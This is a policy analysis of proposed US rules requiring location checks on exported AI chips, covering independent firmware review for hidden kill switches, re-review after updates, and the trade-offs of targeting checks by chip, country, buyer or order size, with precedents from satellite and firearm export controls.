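The value of a clean report can be calculated. Let *p* be the buyer's estimate, before the test, of the chance that the chip contains a hidden off switch. Let *r* be the chance that the tester would find the switch and say so. If the tester reports nothing, the buyer's new estimate should be

*p* × (1 − *r*) / (*p* × (1 − *r*) + 1 − *p*)

The cloud company in the first section expected an 8% chance of a shutdown. Suppose it reached that figure by assuming a 10% chance of a hidden switch and an 80% chance that someone would use it. If it thinks the tester would find a switch 90% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance that one exists from 10% to about 1.1%. The expected loss from a shutdown, *D*, falls from $80 million to about $9 million, and the company stays with the US chip.

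Now suppose an equally skilled lab does the same work, but the company believes Washington would order the lab to keep quiet. The company sees only a 5% chance that the lab would reveal a switch, so a clean report lowers its estimate that one exists from 10% to just 9.5%, and *D* is still about $76 million. Adding $25 million for leaks and compliance brings the total to $101 million. Staying is worth $100 million, so the company leaves.

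| Who chooses the tester | Access to the design | Independence | Risk to trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Full, if the vendor wants a thorough report | Weak, because the tester wants to be hired again | Low |
| US government | Full, if testing is a condition of export | Free of the vendor, but not of the government that buyers fear | Low |
| Buyer's government | Whatever the vendor agrees to show | Free of Washington, but may favor local chipmakers | High |
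| Vendor and buyers jointly | Whatever both sides accept | Strongest | Moderate |

Testers chosen by the vendor get the best access because the vendor trusts them with its source code. Under S.A.F.E., the vendor chooses and pays its reviewer. S.A.F.E. limits this conflict of interest by putting new reviewers on probation for a year and barring any reviewer the vendor controls. The IAPS plan would create a similar conflict, because the importer would choose and pay the tester.

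An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this can matter. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and other economists arranged for some factories to get a randomly assigned auditor instead. A common fund paid these auditors, and another team sometimes checked their readings. In results published in 2013, they were 80% less likely than the other auditors to report falsely that a factory met the limit. Pollution from the factories they audited also fell. BIS could copy this by assigning export auditors at random and repeating a few of their inspections.

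The US government is the natural choice to test whether the mechanism finds diverted chips, because it can demand full access and will rely on the result. But it is unlikely to persuade foreign buyers that a chip has no American kill switch. The H200 rule has the same problem even though the exporter picks the lab, because BIS can disqualify a lab for any reason, which gives the lab an incentive to please BIS.

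A government that buyers trust could examine the chips itself, as Britain did with Huawei's equipment. This is the riskiest arrangement for a vendor, because its source code could reach domestic competitors, or an intelligence agency could keep any flaws it found for its own use. Sharing chip designs abroad may also require an export license. Such a government isn't always neutral, either. China's internet regulator said it was protecting Chinese users' data when it questioned Nvidia about the H20 (Fortune, 2025), but Beijing was also promoting Chinese chips. Smaller countries may have no such motive, but they may lack a lab that can do the work.

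Letting the vendor and buyers choose the lab jointly would suit buyers in third countries best. There is no established way to do this for AI chips, but commercial arbitration offers a model, in which each side names an arbitrator and those two pick a third. The vendor could propose several labs from the S.A.F.E. list, and a group of buyers or their governments could strike out any they distrusted. The lab would examine the source code on the vendor's premises, publish its findings on location, data and disablement, and keep the rest confidential. Its contract should let it publish bad results as well as good ones, because otherwise buyers could not assume that it had found no problems when it reported none.

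### Testing again after each update

An audit of one firmware version is not reliable evidence about the next. AMD announced the MI300X in 2023, and it was still issuing firmware changes for the chip in May of this year (AMD, 2026). A buyer relying on a 2023 audit would now be running code that the auditor never saw.

S.A.F.E. requires a review of every production version. Each public report includes a hash of the firmware it covers, which a buyer can compare with the hash in the chip's attestation. Follow-up reviews focus on what has changed, so they should cost less than the first. Suppose the first review costs $300,000, each follow-up costs $50,000 and the vendor releases 12 updates a year. The first year would cost $900,000, or $3.60 a chip if the vendor sells 250,000 chips.

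The delay caused by a review is a bigger problem than its cost. If a review takes three weeks, a fix for a serious flaw must either wait that long or reach customers before the review is finished. A requirement could let the vendor release urgent fixes immediately and have them reviewed within, say, 30 days. Owners who preferred to wait for the review could keep the previous version without failing the location check. The vendor could misuse the exception by calling every update urgent, so the reviewer should publish how often the vendor uses it.

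Keeping the location code in a small, separate module would reduce the reviewer's work. Chip firmware changes often, mostly for reasons unrelated to location, and the module's hash would stay the same through those updates. Reproducible builds would let the reviewer confirm that the module had not changed. The reviewer would still have to check that new code elsewhere could not control the module or use its connection to the landmark server. A buyer who fears a kill switch would also want a review of any firmware update that affects startup, power or speed.

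The H200 rule requires no further testing after the chips leave the United States. The lab measures speed and memory, which change little after the sale, so one test is enough. But a test for a kill switch would be out of date after the next firmware update.

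## Which chips, countries and buyers to cover

Open code and outside testing can reassure buyers who must run a location check. A narrower rule would exempt some buyers from the check, but smugglers would look for the chips, countries and buyers it didn't cover.

### What counts as a covered chip

Huizenga's June 2026 amendment defines covered products mainly by their Export Control Classification Numbers, the codes that identify which US export rules apply to an item. Number 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain them, such as a server with eight GPUs.

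What puts a processor in 3A090 is mainly its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = *T* × *b*

Here *T* is how many trillion calculations the chip can do per second, and *b* is the number of bits in each number it works with. An H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit calculations per second, so its TPP is 15,840. The top tier of 3A090 starts at a TPP of 4,800. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is also in that tier if its performance density (its TPP divided by its area in square millimeters) is at least 5.92. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimeters has a density of about 6.7, so it is in the top tier. The law firm Willkie explains that the density test stops chipmakers from evading the limit with small, powerful chips that work together.

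The amendment also covers classifications ending in ".z," such as 5A002.z. These apply to products that reach the same performance but are classified under another number for a different reason, such as encryption.

The amendment excludes CPUs, network switches and anything not designed or marketed for data centers. The data center condition exempts ordinary gaming cards, though the amendment does not mention gaming. Some of these cards are powerful enough to be export-controlled. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has a TPP of about 5,300, so three of them have about the same total TPP as one H200, though they have less memory and slower connections. Chinese workshops have rebuilt such cards for servers, so smugglers can use them as an inferior substitute for data center chips. Covering them would extend the check to home users, the group that objected to the Pentium III's serial number.

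This exclusion depends partly on how the seller describes a product. A maker could market a powerful card for office workstations and leave customers to install it in server racks. The amendment requires Commerce to keep revising the definition, but only to ensure that it is limited to data center products.

The definition may also accidentally include high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI processor, because it has its own paragraph in 3A090. A memory chip shipped separately cannot respond to a ping. The November 2026 remote-access rule excludes this memory, and Commerce could also exclude it from location checks.

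### Chips already abroad

The requirement applies only when a chip crosses a border or changes hands abroad, as in an earlier version that the House Rules Committee (2025) published. A foreign company that installed 5,000 chips last year could therefore keep running them unchanged. If it sold 500 to another company in the same country, those 500 would need a mechanism.

Commerce's register could cover more chips, because the June text would let the department verify and record the location of any covered chip that "has been exported," which seems to include chips sold before the law. But the department could demand information only about chips that someone is exporting, re-exporting or transferring, so it might struggle to find the rest.

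Chips inside the United States are exempt, so a smuggler could buy chips there without the security mechanism and export them illegally. Vendors could close this gap by giving American customers the same firmware as everyone else, and they would then have only one version to maintain.

### Four ways to narrow a rule

A government can narrow a rule by chip performance, destination, type of buyer or order size. The remote-access rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 uses versions of all four. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by using the chips remotely in data centers in third countries.

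Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two new license requirements. One applies worldwide when an exporter knows the chips will go into a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, or about 760 H200s. The other applies to exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent company are exempt from the second requirement if the exporter files reports.

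Neither requirement makes anyone install a location check, but a chip security rule could use the same dividing lines.

A location requirement could start at a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000, the ceiling for chips that BIS will consider licensing for China case by case. This would exempt the H200 but cover Blackwell chips such as the B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. The threshold would also suit Nvidia's attestation service, which works only on Blackwell and later chips. But a smuggler could get the raw computing power of one B200 from 2.3 H200s. Designers also build chips to fit just under the limit, as Nvidia did after the first controls in 2022, when it slowed the connections on its A100 and sold the result in China as the A800.

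Commerce could require checks only on chips going to countries where it expects the most diversion. This would produce the most leads per chip checked, but Commerce at first knows a chip's destination only from the exporter's declaration, so a smuggler could avoid the checks by declaring a different country.

**Type of buyer.** Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement applies to neoclouds outside the United States. Many of these companies are new, so a supplier may know little about who uses the chips they rent out. The June amendment would let US companies declare that their chips are accounted for instead of running a check. If a Malaysian cloud company had to run checks while an American competitor nearby did not, the Malaysian company could reasonably suspect protectionism.

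The government can also name individual buyers. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that Malaysia advised data centre operators not to host or serve seven companies, including Megaspeed. This spares honest buyers, but the government has to identify the smugglers first, and they can set up new companies.

**Order size.** Exempting orders below, say, 100 chips would spare universities and start-ups. It would also tempt smugglers to split their orders among shell companies, the weakness Burga found in the AI Diffusion Rule. The remote-access rule is meant to prevent a similar tactic by adding up computing power across linked data centers. A location rule could count all orders from companies with the same owner, if officials could identify the owner.

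### How much a targeted rule catches

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fifth of exported chips go to places that account for 90% of diversion, and that a location check catches 80% of the diverted chips it covers. Requiring the check only in those places would catch 72% of all diversion (0.9 × 0.8) while burdening only 20% of exported chips. Requiring it everywhere would catch 80%, so covering the other four-fifths of exports adds only eight percentage points.

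This assumes that smugglers stay put. If a share *m* of the smuggling in covered places moves to uncovered ones, the targeted rule catches

0.8 × 0.9 × (1 − *m*)

| Share of smuggling that moves (*m*) | Diversion caught by the targeted rule | Diversion caught by a uniform rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 80% |
| A quarter | 54% | 80% |
| Half | 36% | 80% |
| All | 0% | 80% |

The table leaves out the sales lost under the uniform rule. Suppose exporters sell 250,000 chips a year for $30,000 each, smugglers divert 25,000 of them, and a uniform rule drives away a tenth of the buyers in low-risk places. Those buyers would have bought 20,000 chips for $600 million. If no smuggling moves to low-risk places, the uniform rule catches 2,000 more chips than the targeted one, at $300,000 in lost sales per extra chip. If half of the smuggling moves there, it catches 11,000 more, at about $55,000 each.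 Displacement greatly strengthens the case for covering everyone, but in this example the lost sales per extra chip caught still exceed its $30,000 price.

How quickly smugglers would move to a new country depends on what they need there. A smuggler who needs only a company name and a delivery address can move within weeks. One who uses a real data center as cover needs a building and a power supply, which take much longer to arrange.

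Chinese companies may already have used a gap of this kind. In May 2025, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that this left it unclear whether Chinese AI companies could get Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia without the required licenses. A year later, BIS issued guidance saying that Chinese-owned companies had needed licenses since 2023, wherever they were located. The episode shows how a gap can open, but it can't be used to estimate *m* because the number of chips involved is unclear.

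Random checks in low-risk countries could discourage smugglers from moving there. If Commerce checked a random 10% of chips in those countries, a smuggler with 50 chips would have a more than 99% chance of having at least one checked, but so would an honest buyer with 50 chips. If Commerce instead checked a random 10% of buyers each year, it would spare the other 90%, but a smuggler would have only a 10% chance of being checked that year.

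A targeted rule would also suit a small agency. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees under the House committee's version, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. In the earlier example of 250,000 monitored chips, a careful system raised about 250 false alarms. Checking only a fifth of the chips would leave about 50 false alarms, which ten people could investigate much more thoroughly.

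### Naming countries or covering everyone

Governments dislike having their countries listed as smuggling risks. After the November rule, a Singaporean spokesperson said that the country takes its reputation seriously and does not condone companies using it to evade other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026). Singapore's ministries said they were talking to affected companies and to Washington (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026).

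Malaysia has been more willing to comply than Singapore's reaction might suggest. Its trade minister said data center operators should follow the rule (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). The country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, so losing access to American chips would be expensive.

On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept US conditions on chips that American companies make there but would not stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as saying, "we have no other choice." A government in that position may comply while encouraging other suppliers, which would lead more buyers to leave US suppliers later.

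Investors may react before buyers do. Three days before BIS filed the rule, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported that bankers had seen about half of financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers halt. This is weak evidence about location checks because lenders feared a loss of access to chips, and *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) says the projects at risk are those that depend on Chinese demand. A location requirement that let honest companies keep buying might alarm lenders less.

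A uniform rule singles out no country, but it burdens allies for little extra detection. The AI Diffusion Rule tried to avoid both singling out countries and burdening allies. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025) describes a worldwide license requirement with exceptions for sales that BIS considered low-risk. But the rule also sorted all countries into tiers, which offended more of them than a short list would have. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 most trusted countries. Morrison Foerster notes that industry, partners and allies protested before the Trump administration abandoned the rule.

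A compromise would require some verification everywhere but vary the method by risk, which the June text allows. A German company might submit an annual inventory, while a new reseller in a high-risk country might run a latency check. Smugglers would gain less by moving to another country, because they would still have to account for their chips. The inventories would need occasional inspections, since a smuggler could invent the figures.

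### One vendor or all of them

The risk of losing customers to AMD discourages Nvidia from imposing a strict check alone. A law that covers every US vendor removes this problem, but buyers who still refuse the check will go to non-US vendors.

Suppose that 10% of buyers would switch from Nvidia to AMD over a check on Nvidia chips alone, but only 4% would switch to a foreign supplier over a national rule requiring the check on all US chips. The national rule loses fewer buyers because Huawei's chips are harder to adopt than AMD's. But the lost sales go to foreign suppliers, whose chips the US has no chance of checking. If AMD voluntarily adopted an equally good check, the result would be much the same as under the national rule, because the 4% would still switch to a foreign supplier.

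Some foreign chips might also be subject to the requirements. US export controls can cover a chip made abroad with American technology, and Covington says the January 2025 rules extended this principle for advanced AI chips to every destination. The November rule kept that change. A South Korean AI chip made with American equipment could therefore need a security mechanism too, at least legally. This limits buyers' alternatives, but it also rewards any supplier that can remove American technology from its products.

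### Satellites after 1999

Satellite makers have already faced such an incentive. After launch failures in China in the 1990s, two American satellite makers were suspected of giving Chinese engineers advice that could improve missiles. In October 1998, while a congressional committee was still investigating, Congress passed a law moving commercial communications satellites from Commerce's control to the State Department's munitions list. The committee later concluded that both companies had given such advice. From March 1999, the satellites were subject to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), even when the buyers were allies. A single American part on the list could bring an entire foreign satellite under these rules.

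The French company Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, responded with a satellite it described as "ITAR-free." The design avoided controlled American parts so that customers could launch on inexpensive Chinese rockets, which ITAR did not allow for satellites containing those parts. The first one launched in 2005 for a Hong Kong operator. In 2011, the Paris-based operator Eutelsat launched one on a Chinese rocket, so the design also appealed to a buyer in an allied country.

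*The Space Review*, an online magazine, reported in 2006 that American companies' average share of commercial satellite manufacturing had dropped from 83% before 1999 to 50% afterward. Industry groups often quoted a steeper decline, from 73% of satellite exports in 1995 to 25% in 2005. The second comparison begins four years before the rule, so it may include losses that the rule did not cause.

The cause is disputed. Manufacturers blamed slow licensing and uncertainty about approval. In a survey that BIS published in 2014, space companies attributed roughly $1 billion to $2 billion in lost sales from 2009 to 2012 to export controls, but companies that wanted looser rules had a reason to give high figures. Demand for satellites had also collapsed after the telecom boom ended, just as European makers were becoming stronger competitors. So few satellites were ordered each year that a handful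 of contracts could move the percentages considerably. Fewer than a dozen ITAR-free satellites were ever launched, so those satellites alone account for only a small part of the decline.

Later figures make the effect even harder to isolate. American companies earned about 70% of satellite manufacturing revenue in 2013, before the rules changed, according to the Satellite Industry Association. That figure includes US government satellite contracts, which foreign companies had little chance of winning.

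Reform took 15 years, partly because the 1998 law had put satellites on the munitions list and only Congress could let the president remove them. Congress gave him that power in January 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to Commerce's control in November 2014. The ban on exports to China remained, so the government had in effect replaced a broad rule with a narrower one that distinguished between allies and the country it was worried about.

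The satellite precedent supports sparing allies, but it is a poor basis for estimating how many chip buyers would leave. Satellite operators could switch to experienced European manufacturers, while buyers of AI chips have no comparable alternative for training large models. Satellite customers also had to wait for a license, whereas a location check need not delay a sale. The closest parallel is the November rule, which Morrison Foerster says has a "see-through" effect because US-origin chips remain controlled after someone builds them into a foreign product. That gives chip buyers the same reason to look for products without American parts that satellite buyers had.

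### Whether a narrow rule stays narrow

A buyer not covered by a narrow rule has reason to expect that the rule will be expanded. According to Covington, the US government first limited exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and had expanded the controls five times by January 2025. Since then it has abandoned one set of rules and introduced another. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, told readers in the region that the defense bill could bring further restrictions.

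Because the June amendment excludes products outside data centers in its definition of a covered chip, that exclusion binds Commerce more tightly than the clause on kill switches does. The amendment's geographical limits are looser. Without a new law, Commerce could add any country to the list of forbidden destinations and change which regions and buyers need which mechanism.

An exempt buyer still faces an expected cost, which is the chance of losing the exemption multiplied by the loss that would follow. If a German company sees a 40% chance that the rule will reach it within five years and expects that to cost $30 million, its expected cost is $12 million. Promising to exempt chips already installed would reduce that figure. The June text largely exempts those chips already, because its requirements apply only when a chip moves or changes hands.

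But the government can still put pressure on owners of installed chips who plan to buy more, by threatening to restrict future exports to them. In guidance issued on May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) said that legitimate data center operators did not have to stop using chips they already had. Under the November rule, operators already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions."

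A sunset clause would end the requirement on a fixed date unless Congress renewed it. The June amendment has none. A five-year limit would force lawmakers to look at how many smugglers the checks had found and how many customers had left, but foreign buyers might not trust Congress to let the requirement expire. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies, also has an expiry date, and Congress extended it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Vendors might also invest less in a mechanism that could soon become unnecessary.

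A review clause could be more useful if it made requirements as easy to remove as to expand. The June text requires Commerce to consider improvements to the mechanisms every year for several years, but not to review which countries still need them. Its annual study of foreign competition could lead to a waiver, but only under strict conditions.

Firearm export rules show how broad a country list can become and how a review can reverse it. In April 2024, BIS announced that it would normally refuse licenses for gun exports to 36 countries, including Malaysia and Indonesia, because of the risk of diversion or misuse, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Unveils New Restrictions on Firearm Exports* (2024). BIS reversed most of the policy seventeen months later, and its *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2025) cites manufacturers' estimates that the restrictions would cost them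 hundreds of millions of dollars a year in sales. The reversal followed a change of president, so countries on the list could not have counted on it or earned it by improving their controls.

A chip rule could set in advance the test a country must pass to come off the list. For instance, Commerce could inspect 300 randomly chosen chips in a country each year and remove the country after two years in which none was missing. If 1% of the country's chips were missing, a sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. Malaysia would then have a reason to pursue smugglers itself, and its cloud companies would know what could end the extra checks. Commerce would still need to inspect chips there occasionally after removing a country, because smugglers would notice the change.
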